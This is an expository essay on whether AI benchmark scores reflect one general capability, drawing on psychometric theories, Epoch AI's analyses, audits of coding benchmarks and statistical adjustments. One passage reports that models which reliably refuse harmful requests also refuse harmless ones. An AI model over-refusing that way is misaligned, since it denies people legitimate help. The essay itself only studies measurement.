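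Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, and Spearman objected to this. In later versions Thomson left them to chance. Tredoux (2025), in a commentary on the dispute, sets out the derivation. Let the mind contain N small, independent elements, and let two tests use each element with probabilities p₁ and p₂. On average the tests use p₁N and p₂N elements and share p₁p₂N. The dice formula then gives

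r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If both tests use the same fraction p, their correlation is p, so tests that each draw on 73% of the elements correlate at 0.73. A test that draws on 90% of the elements and one that draws on 40% correlate at √0.36, or 0.60. The square root of p is equivalent to a test's loading, because the correlation between two tests is the product of their square roots, just as it is the product of their loadings in a single-factor model. Scores produced by a pool of thousands of elements therefore pass the strictest check for a single factor.

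Thomson showed that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping group factors. He thought the mathematics left open whether general ability exists, and he warned readers not to conclude that it doesn't.

### Mutualism and process overlap

Thomson's elements never affect one another, but mutualism allows such effects. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) introduced the theory and compared the mind to a lake. Biologists who measure water quality and the number and diversity of species in many lakes might find that all the measures correlate. They would not have to assume a single quality that makes some lakes better than others, because the parts of an ecosystem sustain one another. Abilities could also sustain one another. For example, a child with a better short-term memory develops better strategies, which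 make more efficient use of short-term memory.

In the model, each ability x starts low, grows quickly and then levels off, much as a population does when resources run short. Each has its own limit K, and support from the other abilities raises the final level above it. Once growth stops,

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

where M_ij is the strength of the support that ability j gives to ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The limits can be completely unrelated, and the finished abilities will still correlate. With two abilities and limits that vary equally, a support strength of 0.43 in each direction produces a correlation of 0.73. With ten abilities, a strength of just under 0.09 is enough, because each ability receives help from nine others. Weak links, in other words, can add up to a strong general factor. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive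 Development and Intelligence*, note that when all the links are equally strong, mutualism implies exactly the same table of covariances as a single factor with equal loadings.

Testing people repeatedly can distinguish theories that a single round of testing cannot. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Unlike the standard theory of a general factor, mutualism predicts this two-way effect.

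Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, revised Thomson's idea differently. They distinguish processes that only one kind of test needs, such as those specific to verbal material, from executive processes, which control attention and hold information in mind. Many kinds of test draw on overlapping sets of executive processes, and use these more often than the specialised ones. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that, in the formal version of the theory, a strong process can make up for a weak one within the same domain, but nothing makes up for a weak executive process.

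Suppose someone taking a vocabulary test keeps the instructions in mind on 60% of questions and knows the necessary words on 90%. If the two are independent and a correct answer requires both, the score is 54%. A perfect vocabulary would raise it only to 60%. Forgetting the instructions as often on a spatial reasoning test would also cap that score at 60%, so scores in unrelated subjects fall together. A language model that loses track of long instructions would have much the same problem in coding and in science.

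Kovacs and Conway also stress that a factor describes differences between people, not a mechanism inside any one of them. They write that the last survivor of a meteor collision would still have mental abilities but would not have g. The evidence from inside individuals favours several abilities. Damage to one part of the brain can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, while damage elsewhere can do the opposite. Average scores have also risen unevenly between generations, by as much as 15 IQ points per generation on tests of abstract reasoning but by only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic.

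If no single ability causes the scores, an IQ is a summary of many abilities and does not cause any of them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore interpret it as an index. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues explain the difference with thermometers and economic indices. A set of poor thermometers agrees because the temperature causes all the readings. An economic index also summarizes many figures, but a change in the index does not cause anything in the economy. A capability index for AI models could measure a single underlying ability or only summarize many abilities, and its formula would be the same in both cases.

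### A defence of general ability

Psychologists who believe in a causal general ability have answered these theories. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised against Thomson's sampling theory. First, some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although the theory implies that they draw on few elements. Second, some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while closely related ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage can have very specific effects, whereas the loss of shared elements should impair everything a little. Kovacs and Conway use the same kind of evidence from brain damage to argue against a single ability, so the third objection is awkward for both sides. By 2017, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues also doubted that the findings behind the objections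 were robust.

A more positive argument is that separate test batteries agree. Krakauer cites a finding that general factors from independently constructed batteries correlate above 0.95 in people, which makes it unlikely that the factor is an accident of one choice of tests. But the shared-effort example would produce the same level of agreement. Averaging ten tests in that example shrinks the variance of the specific part to 0.027 and leaves the variance from effort at 0.73. Two such averages from entirely different tests correlate at 0.73 / 0.757, or 0.96. This agreement shows that the tests share something stable, but it could still lie outside the person or the model.

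Tredoux argues that because any element in Thomson's model can contribute to any test, each element is already a small piece of general ability. Without that assumption, the shared elements would have no effect and the tests would not correlate. On this view, Thomson kept g but divided it into many "little gs", restating the same model in different terms. Tredoux adds that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so a mind cannot solve them merely by using more elements. A theory of general intelligence therefore also has to explain what coordinates the steps.

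This objection is a strong one for AI models, where the practical question is whether training on one thing improves another. The human theories propose causes other than a single ability, but they still imply that skills are connected. If each test draws on 73% of the pool of elements, training that strengthens every element test A uses also strengthens 73% of the elements test B uses. In the mutualism example with ten abilities, raising the limit of one ability raises each of the others by about 30% as much. The table compares these gains with those for one ability and for shared effort. Tests A and B correlate at 0.73 in every row.

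| Source of the correlation | Gain on test B when training raises test A by 10 points |
|---|---|
| One general ability | 10 |
| Overlapping elements (Thomson) | 7.3 |
| Mutual support among ten abilities | 3.0 |
| Shared effort on separate skills | 0 |

Process overlap has no single value, because the gain depends on whether training improves an executive process or a specialised one.

Sceptics about AI models therefore get less support from the human precedent than they might expect. Thomson and his successors show that scores can correlate strongly without a single underlying ability, but not that the skills are narrow. In Thomson's model, most of the benefit of training on one test carries over to the next. If an AI model's skills are as narrow as Sutskever suspects, the correlation must come mainly from outside the AI model, from the budgets and priorities of the companies that build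 it.

### The second component in Epoch AI's data

If priorities matter, companies with different priorities should produce models with different profiles. Epoch AI looked for such profiles in the scores behind its index. It kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, using the best result for any model with several reasoning settings. It converted each score p, as a fraction, into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than one from 50% to 90%. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases, weighting the closest most heavily.

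Besides the general component, which explains half of the variance, the analysis found a second component of borderline significance. It has positive weights for one group of benchmarks and negative weights for another.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
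| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | questions about videos | −0.35 |

A high value on this component means that a model is better at agentic tasks than its overall level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's analyst first described the pattern in roughly those terms, and a colleague identified it as Claude. The five highest values all belong to versions of Anthropic's Claude, from the 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest all belong to OpenAI models. These include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which is possible because this second component is uncorrelated with the first and so reflects a model's profile regardless of its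 general level.

Epoch AI suspects that Claude models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics because Anthropic chose to focus on agentic coding and did not put similar effort into mathematics. If a single general capability drove benchmark scores, the work on coding should have raised mathematics scores just as much.

Yet Epoch AI calls the second component "not very strong evidence" for the contingent world. Its statistical significance is doubtful, and much of its appeal is that it fits what people already believe about Anthropic's priorities. The estimates for missing scores may also have sharpened the pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model are likely to be other Claude models, so the method may have filled gaps in one Claude model's scores using the scores of others. The component also measures only relative strengths, so agentic training could have improved Claude's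 mathematics considerably and still left it behind models trained directly for mathematics. The second component is therefore evidence against the strictest deep world, where only the one ability matters, but it is compatible with a large general capability and some specialisation.

Krakauer found a different division in his five benchmarks. After he removed the first component, scores on competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) still correlated at 0.59, and scores on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval) at 0.53. Most of the other correlations were negative, and the average over all ten pairs was −0.24. Krakauer reads the negative values as a sign that the general factor hides specialisation. However, removing the first component from five equally correlated tests always leaves each pair correlated at −1/4, so the calculation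 alone would produce almost exactly the average he found. Only the two positive correlations are informative, and they are based on 19 models.

### What laboratories buy

Epoch AI considers the companies' spending better evidence than the second component. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain examined the market for RL environments by speaking or corresponding with 18 people at leading AI companies, newer laboratories and start-ups that build environments. Environments for mathematics and coding came first, but demand was growing quickly for "enterprise workflows", such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating customer records. Suppliers build working copies of Excel, Airbnb's website or a Bloomberg terminal, then write tasks for the model to complete in them. Anthropic also works with Benchling on biology, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping.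 Barber and Denain did not know the terms of these partnerships, but thought the partners probably often help create environments or tasks.

Interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks.

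These purchases are hard to reconcile with the strictest deep world. If training on any task raised the same ability, a company would have good reason to buy mostly mathematics tasks. They are among the easiest to produce, because they need only problems with checkable answers, not simulated software. But one interviewee thought that purchases of mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and the founder of an environment company said that these tasks do not transfer as well to other capabilities. That is one supplier's impression, and suppliers profit from selling a separate set of tasks for every field. Companies might also have bought less mathematics because their models had already mastered much of it.

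Epoch AI itself points out that companies could be buying specialised data on this scale even if RL generalises very well from task to task. Suppose a mathematics task improved a model's spreadsheet work 70% as much as a spreadsheet task at the same price. A company whose customers use spreadsheets would still buy the spreadsheet task, so its purchases would look much the same whether transfer was 70% or 10%. Direct practice is also cheap compared with the other costs. Barber and Denain give a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so even a small advantage over relying on transfer could justify the price of an environment.

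Companies may buy varied tasks to get general skills. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that models trained on checkable tasks across many environments spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories told them that tasks should not be disparate but should "leverage common skills". A buyer with that aim wants something closer to Thomson's overlapping elements than to separate skills. Total spending does not show which aim succeeds. Spending per field would be better evidence, because if skills transfer well, a company should need fewer tasks for each new field than it needed for the last. But this market is largely secret, and Barber and Denain publish no such figures.

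The two worlds lead to different forecasts even where they agree on current scores. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training models on everything they want them to do. In the contingent world, scores could keep rising across the board for as long as growth and investment paid for the data and computing power. But generalisation would help little, and "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Models would improve very little at any kind of work for which nobody had bought training tasks, even while the index kept rising.

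## The case that benchmarks share the same blind spots

If a driving school gave its pupils ten written tests on topics such as road signs, stopping distances and right of way, the marks would probably correlate, and one factor might account for most of the variance. The school would still learn little about how well the pupils drive, because none of the tests involves driving, and ten more written tests would not change that.

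Benchmarks may all fail to measure the same ability. If no test in a battery requires a certain ability, differences between models in that ability don't affect the scores or the correlations among them. Tests that correlate at 0.9 with one another could all correlate at zero with a task outside the battery.

The abilities that benchmarks leave out cannot explain why their scores correlate. For scores to correlate, models must differ in something that affects all the tests. On a driving school's written tests, for example, students might differ in how well they know the rules, but also in how fast they read or how much they have practiced with exam papers. The case for shared blind spots therefore claims both that benchmarks leave out abilities that real work requires and that some models are better than others at the kind of task benchmarks have in common.

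### What benchmark tasks have in common

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, is more realistic than most benchmarks but still greatly simplifies the work. As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task comes from a bug that the developers of an open-source project have already fixed. The model receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a change, which counts as correct only if it passes a set of tests that the model cannot see. The model has nobody to consult, whereas maintainers and contributors often worked out the original fixes in long exchanges, as OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

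Most benchmarks share five features with this one.

- The problem statement is complete, or at least the test makers intend it to be. A worker often has to find out what the client wants.
- The task is short compared with a project that runs for months.
- A program or an answer key can check the result.
- The model has no colleagues to ask, persuade or wait for.
- Nothing the model does has lasting consequences. The tester resets the software after each run, so a careless shortcut never causes trouble later.

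*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common these features are. Twenty-nine experts classified the tasks and scoring of 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Exact matching with a correct answer was part of the scoring for 81%, and human ratings for only 13%. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers classifying the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

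Some newer benchmarks lack one or two of these features. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts in each field write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the results as a whole, so there is no answer key. SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released as a harder alternative to SWE-bench Verified, has longer tasks. The Agent Company, one of the tests in Epoch AI's data, includes simulated colleagues whom the model can message. In the Factorio Learning Environment, a badly planned factory can hamper whatever the model builds next, though only until the game ends. Test makers find it harder to do without a complete problem statement, because they usually can't grade answers fairly if they leave out something essential. Reviewers treat such a task as defective, and when they repair or remove it, they also remove a difficulty that is common at work.

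### A worked example

Suppose that 40% of the variance in each benchmark's scores comes from one capability, 35% from skill with the format that all the benchmarks share, and 25% from factors unique to that benchmark, and that these three sources are uncorrelated. Suppose also that the same capability accounts for 40% of the variance in the quality of real work. The rest comes from abilities that no benchmark requires, and skill with the test format has no effect on the quality of the work.

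Suppose a general capability explains 40% of the variance in scores on each benchmark and in performance on real work, and the benchmarks' common format explains another 35% of the variance in their scores. Two benchmarks would then correlate at 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.73. A benchmark and real work share only the capability, so they would correlate at √0.40 × √0.40 = 0.40.

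One might hope that averaging many benchmarks would solve the problem. The unique parts do cancel out, but the format part remains because it is the same in every test. The average of k benchmarks has a variance of 0.75 + 0.25/k, and its covariance with work is still 0.40, so its correlation with work is

r = 0.40 / √(0.75 + 0.25/k)

This gives a correlation with work of 0.45 for ten benchmarks, and adding more benchmarks never raises it above 0.46. An index with a correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variance in work.

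The split between capability and format in this example is invented, and other splits produce the same correlations between benchmarks. In every row of the table, 25% of each benchmark's variance is unique to that benchmark, and the capability accounts for 40% of the variance in work.

| Capability | Shared format | Correlation between benchmarks | One benchmark with work | Index of many with work |
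|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmarks have the same correlations in all four rows, and therefore the same principal components and loadings, so no analysis of those correlations can show which row is right. Even in the top row, where format has no effect, the index predicts work imperfectly, because most of the variance in work comes from other sources.

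Part of skill with a format may be following the instructions for the answer. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require a structured output, such as JSON (a standard layout for data), which is itself difficult for some models. They also note that complicated instructions can hurt weaker models most. A model that often gets the layout wrong will lose marks in chemistry and history alike. This probably matters less among the leading models.

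Phrasing is another possibility. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, start from the classical theory of tests, in which a score is the true value plus a random error that averages out. They argue that AI models break this assumption, because wording, settings and surrounding context shift performance systematically. They write the score on a question roughly as

score = true value + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

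Benchmark makers normally write each question in only one way, so they can't average out the effect of phrasing. If a model does unusually well with exam-style wording, it will have that advantage on every benchmark that uses such wording.

### Measuring several traits by several methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix as a way to detect shared effects of this kind. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. For example, teachers and classmates could both rate a group of children for diligence and friendliness. If the ratings are sound, the teachers' and classmates' ratings of diligence should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely with each other than with the ratings of friendliness (discriminant validity).

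The teachers' ratings of diligence might instead correlate strongly with their own ratings of friendliness and only weakly with the classmates' ratings of diligence. That would suggest that the teachers had mostly recorded a general impression of each child. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from how something is measured, such as the 35% for shared format in the worked example.

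For AI models, the traits could be coding and science, and the methods could be short tasks graded automatically and long projects with incomplete briefs, judged by specialists. To extend the worked example, suppose that 0.10 of each test's unique variance belongs to its subject, and that the long projects have a format effect that is also 0.35 but unrelated to that of the short tasks. The next table compares this case with one that has no method variance and in which the capability accounts for 0.75.

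| Two tests with | Correlation with method variance | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|
| the same subject and the same method | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| different subjects and the same method | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| the same subject and different methods | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| different subjects and different methods | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The two cases differ only where the method changes. This matters for the most obvious reply to the blind-spot view, which is that correlations stay high between categories of benchmark. Epoch AI's categories are mainly subjects, so its comparison resembles the first two rows. It is good evidence against a separate skill for each subject, but it cannot rule out a format effect common to all the subjects.

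The reply is stronger than that, however, because existing batteries cover varied tasks. Epoch AI's data include science questions, software repair, work on a simulated desktop and questions about videos. A format skill that raised scores on all of these would have to be very broad, perhaps the ability to complete any short task with a clear goal. Many people would call that a general capability, and much paid work includes such tasks. A skill that broad would also be less like the drilled contest skill that Sutskever had in mind.

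*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a trait-by-method table for language models. Its four methods are asking a question directly, paraphrasing it, asking it in another language, and asking it with the model in an assigned persona. Such a table would show how much a result depends on the prompt, but it would not reveal an ability that matters only in long projects or in work with other people, because all four methods are ways of asking a question.

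### Format and subject in 48 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. The paper grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. It excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended heavily on output formatting, leaving 48.

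Among the capability tests, benchmarks for different concepts often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept. Desai and colleagues tested this on individual questions by predicting held-out answers, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that a correct answer gets a higher prediction than a wrong one. Using separate scores raised that chance by only 0.011 when they paired a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" therefore hardly help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. A general capability could produce this result, but so could a shared format.

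The tests of social bias come closer to the design Campbell and Fiske proposed, because several of them measure both racial and gender bias. If these tests measured two distinct biases, two tests of gender bias should agree well. But the race and gender versions of the same benchmark agreed better with each other than with another benchmark's test of the same bias, so scores depended more on the benchmark's design than on the bias it was supposed to measure.

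Desai and colleagues also compared three scoring formats across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal: multiple choice, free answers that a program matches with a key, and free answers that another language model judges. A shared format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between tests judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that a language model judges.

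This is direct evidence that the measurement method affects how models rank, but it does not show how large the effect is in a battery of capability tests. Format and concept overlap in these data, since many of the tests judged by a model may also test refusal. Multiple-choice tests and free-answer tests scored against a key did not separate cleanly, so switching between those two common formats seems to matter less. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not remove the dominant general dimension before comparing concepts. They suggest subtracting the first principal component in future work to show whether narrower concepts then become visible.

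Their safety results count against the idea that skill at taking benchmarks raises every score. Correlations between tests of the same safety concept were often weak and sometimes negative. Models that reliably refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones, so they score well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. Allowing for separate abilities improved the predictions for those pairs by 0.062, several times the improvement for reasoning and knowledge. Evidently two tests do not agree just because both are benchmarks. But safety tests often measure what a model is willing to do, so a skill that helps a model find correct answers might not affect them.

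### Which benchmarks get built, noticed and kept

The benchmarks in a battery are not a random sample of possible tests. Limits on labour and computing are enough to favour short tasks that a program can grade. Desai and colleagues left out tests that require human grading, so that they could automate the scoring, and tests with several turns of conversation, to limit the computing. Those decisions were reasonable for a study that already took about 1,050 hours on a high-end processor, but researchers who leave out such tests cannot find out what they would have added.

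About 43% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues reuse data from existing benchmarks, at least in part. Two tests that share questions will agree simply because of the overlap. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be readily available, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

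Developers then decide which results to publish, and those results may cover less than they appear to. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. A reader who sees it rise along with mathematics scores may take this as separate evidence of progress on bias, when both scores partly measure reasoning.

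A test's survival depends partly on whether it still separates the leading models. When models approached the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the new test as harder and "inspired by the original SWE-Bench design". A harder test of the same type keeps the scores informative about the best models, but it also keeps the format, so developers can continue the same kind of training. Any practice tasks they have built that resemble the old test will probably help with the new one, whether or not they help with anything else.

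Maintainers can also strengthen the agreement between tests by removing questions that do not fit the usual ranking. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked models by strength, asked each model every question 20 times, and flagged questions that stronger models answered correctly less often than weaker ones, by more than chance would readily explain. Depending on the set of models, they flagged 48 to 58% of questions on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and 4 to 8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. They inspect flagged questions because the answer key may be wrong, but a flagged question may also require something the stronger models lack. If maintainers deleted every flagged question without inspecting it, the remaining questions would agree better simply because the exceptions had been removed.

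The average correlation between benchmarks can rise simply because people stop using the ones that disagree with the rest. Suppose that six of ten tests correlate with one another at 0.80, and that the other four don't correlate with any test. The average over all 45 pairs is 0.27. If those four get no attention and fall out of use, the average rises to 0.80, even though the models haven't changed. How often this happens is unknown. There may also be good reason to drop a test that disagrees with all the others, since a test full of errors would show the same pattern.

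### Two audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI had recruited software engineers to select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with three experts reviewing each candidate. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) were flawed. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, such as using a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem statement. Others checked for features that the statement did not mention.

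The audit also found contamination: models had seen the test material in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

A few months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI put the share at about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's independent audit, puts the share of tasks that are impossible to solve as written lower, at 15 to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company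 Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions from the projects' recorded history.

A pass rate of 80.3%, which means about 144 failed tasks, is suspiciously high for such a benchmark. In OpenAI's automated review, the main fault in about 30 of the 200 broken tasks was that the tests were too lenient. The other 170 had overly strict tests or a missing or misleading instruction. Even if all 144 failures were among those 170, the model must have passed at least 26 tasks that the written instructions should not have been enough to solve. Using the engineers' figures, the minimum is 36. The model could have remembered the original code or guessed well what the maintainers wanted. Either would raise scores on similar benchmarks without a matching gain in the ability to repair unfamiliar software.

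Most flaws of this kind cannot explain why benchmarks correlate, because random errors weaken correlations. But contamination can strengthen correlations if some models have trained on more public test material than others, since that would raise their scores on many benchmarks at once.

### Capability and other sources of rank

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to measure how much of a model's leaderboard position comes from sources other than its capability. They used more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which anyone could submit models. Many entries were variants of the same few base models.

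The analysis divided the variance in scores among several sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, but these don't affect how models rank when they are all tested on the same benchmarks. Who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, its architecture for 4%, and the type of tuning for 2%. Most of the rest came from combinations of these sources and from unexplained variation. Excluding benchmark difficulty, the submitter accounted for about 15% of the variance.

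Some of that 15% may reflect real capability. The contributor category includes differences in documentation and in how people submitted their models, but also differences in training data, computing power and skill, which can make a model more capable. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the variance noise only for someone who wants to know what the architecture contributes.

Hardy and colleagues' analysis of individual questions is more relevant to blind spots. They found a strong general factor whichever questions they sampled, and a model with this factor plus a smaller one for each benchmark gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. Yet every structure they tried underestimated the correlations between questions from different benchmarks, and the more flexible structures still fitted well when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Pairs of questions shared something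 that neither the general factor nor the benchmark label captured, and they attribute part of this to shared artefacts of evaluation. The general factor held up in their checks, but they also detected other common influences that they could not identify.

They then ranked the models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for contributor and tuning. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% stayed there. Scores at the top of a leaderboard are often close together, so a small correction can move a model many places. The broad order of models is much more reliable than the order of the leaders, which is usually what buyers and journalists care about.

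In one result, skill with a format seems to come at the expense of another ability. Models set up for chat instructions did much better on the part of performance specific to IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, but worse on the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The effect on MuSR varied considerably between samples of questions, and Hardy and colleagues only suggest a trade-off. If the trade-off is real, tuning that makes a model easier to test could raise its scores on some benchmarks while reducing a less obvious ability.

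### What would count against the claim

The claim that benchmarks share blind spots can be tested only when its proponents name a task on which high-scoring models should do badly. Otherwise they can always object, perhaps fairly, that the tests lack some other feature, for example because the colleagues in a new benchmark are simulated or because the tasks that specialists judge last only a day. GDPval is a useful case because it uses human judgement instead of an answer key. If skill with checkable answers produced most of the correlation, models should rank quite differently on GDPval than on exam-style tests. Results on unfamiliar tests and in real work can refute a claim about a specific blind spot in a way that another analysis of the same benchmarks cannot.

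A researcher could also test for blind spots by changing one feature of a task at a time. For example, each task in a set of software tasks could have two versions with the same code and the same final check. One version states every requirement, and the other omits an essential requirement that the model can learn only if it thinks to ask a colleague. If models rank almost the same on both, the complete version missed little. If some of the best models on the complete version fall far behind on the other, the researcher has found an ability that the complete version missed. Developers could then train for that ability, so a blind spot that exists this year may be gone the next.

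Such an experiment needs many models. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.40 between the versions has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8, which includes the 0.75 expected if the change made no difference. With 50 models, the interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.61, which excludes 0.75. Testing 50 models is practical when a program does the grading, but much less so when every model must complete a month-long project and specialists must read the results.

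## Whether one factor remains after release date and model size are removed

Newer models beat older ones on almost every benchmark, and larger models usually beat smaller ones. In a sample that spans several years, benchmark scores will therefore correlate strongly even if the skills they test have nothing in common. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. But if models have a general capability, scores should also correlate among models of similar age and size, which researchers can check using existing scores.

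Spearman adjusted his class rankings for age to remove a similar effect. The effect of release date can be large. Suppose that average scores in mathematics and biology both rise by 20 points a year, and that models released on the same day vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently in the two subjects. If release dates are spread evenly over three years, the trend adds a variance of 20² × 3²/12 = 300 to each score, and the variation among models released on the same day adds 100. The scores share only the trend, so their correlation is 300/400 = 0.75. Among models released within a single six-month period, the trend adds a variance of only about 8, and the correlation is 0.08.

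### Partial correlation and date adjustment

A partial correlation estimates how well two tests would agree if all the models had the same release date. For tests x and y and date z, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The product r_xz × r_yz is the correlation that the shared trend alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result because each test has less variance once the trend is removed. Suppose two tests correlate with each other at 0.80 and each correlates with date at 0.70. The trend alone would produce a correlation of 0.49, and the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.61. To explain the whole 0.80, date would have to correlate at 0.89 with both tests.

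Adjusting for release date gives the same result by a different method. The analyst fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, subtracts the score the line predicts for each model's release date, and correlates the remainders. In Krakauer's data, for example, scores on the competition mathematics test MATH rise by 34 points a year, so a model released six months after another should score 17 points higher. If it scores only 10 points higher, its remainder is 7 points lower than the earlier model's. The same method works for model size, usually with the logarithm of the parameter count in place of the date.

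Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, so fitting a straight line can fail to remove all of the trend. If two tests follow the same curve, the line will be wrong in the same way for both, and these errors will still correlate.

### Removing model size

Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores of 4,395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models ranged from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. His 19 tests are all subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. They include detecting sarcasm, keeping track of objects that people swap, and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. Every question is multiple choice, so some of the correlation between subtask scores may come from the shared format.

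For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of parameter count, starting from the score expected from random guessing. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. After he subtracted the curves, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49% (from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19). Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but about three quarters of the average correlation remains.

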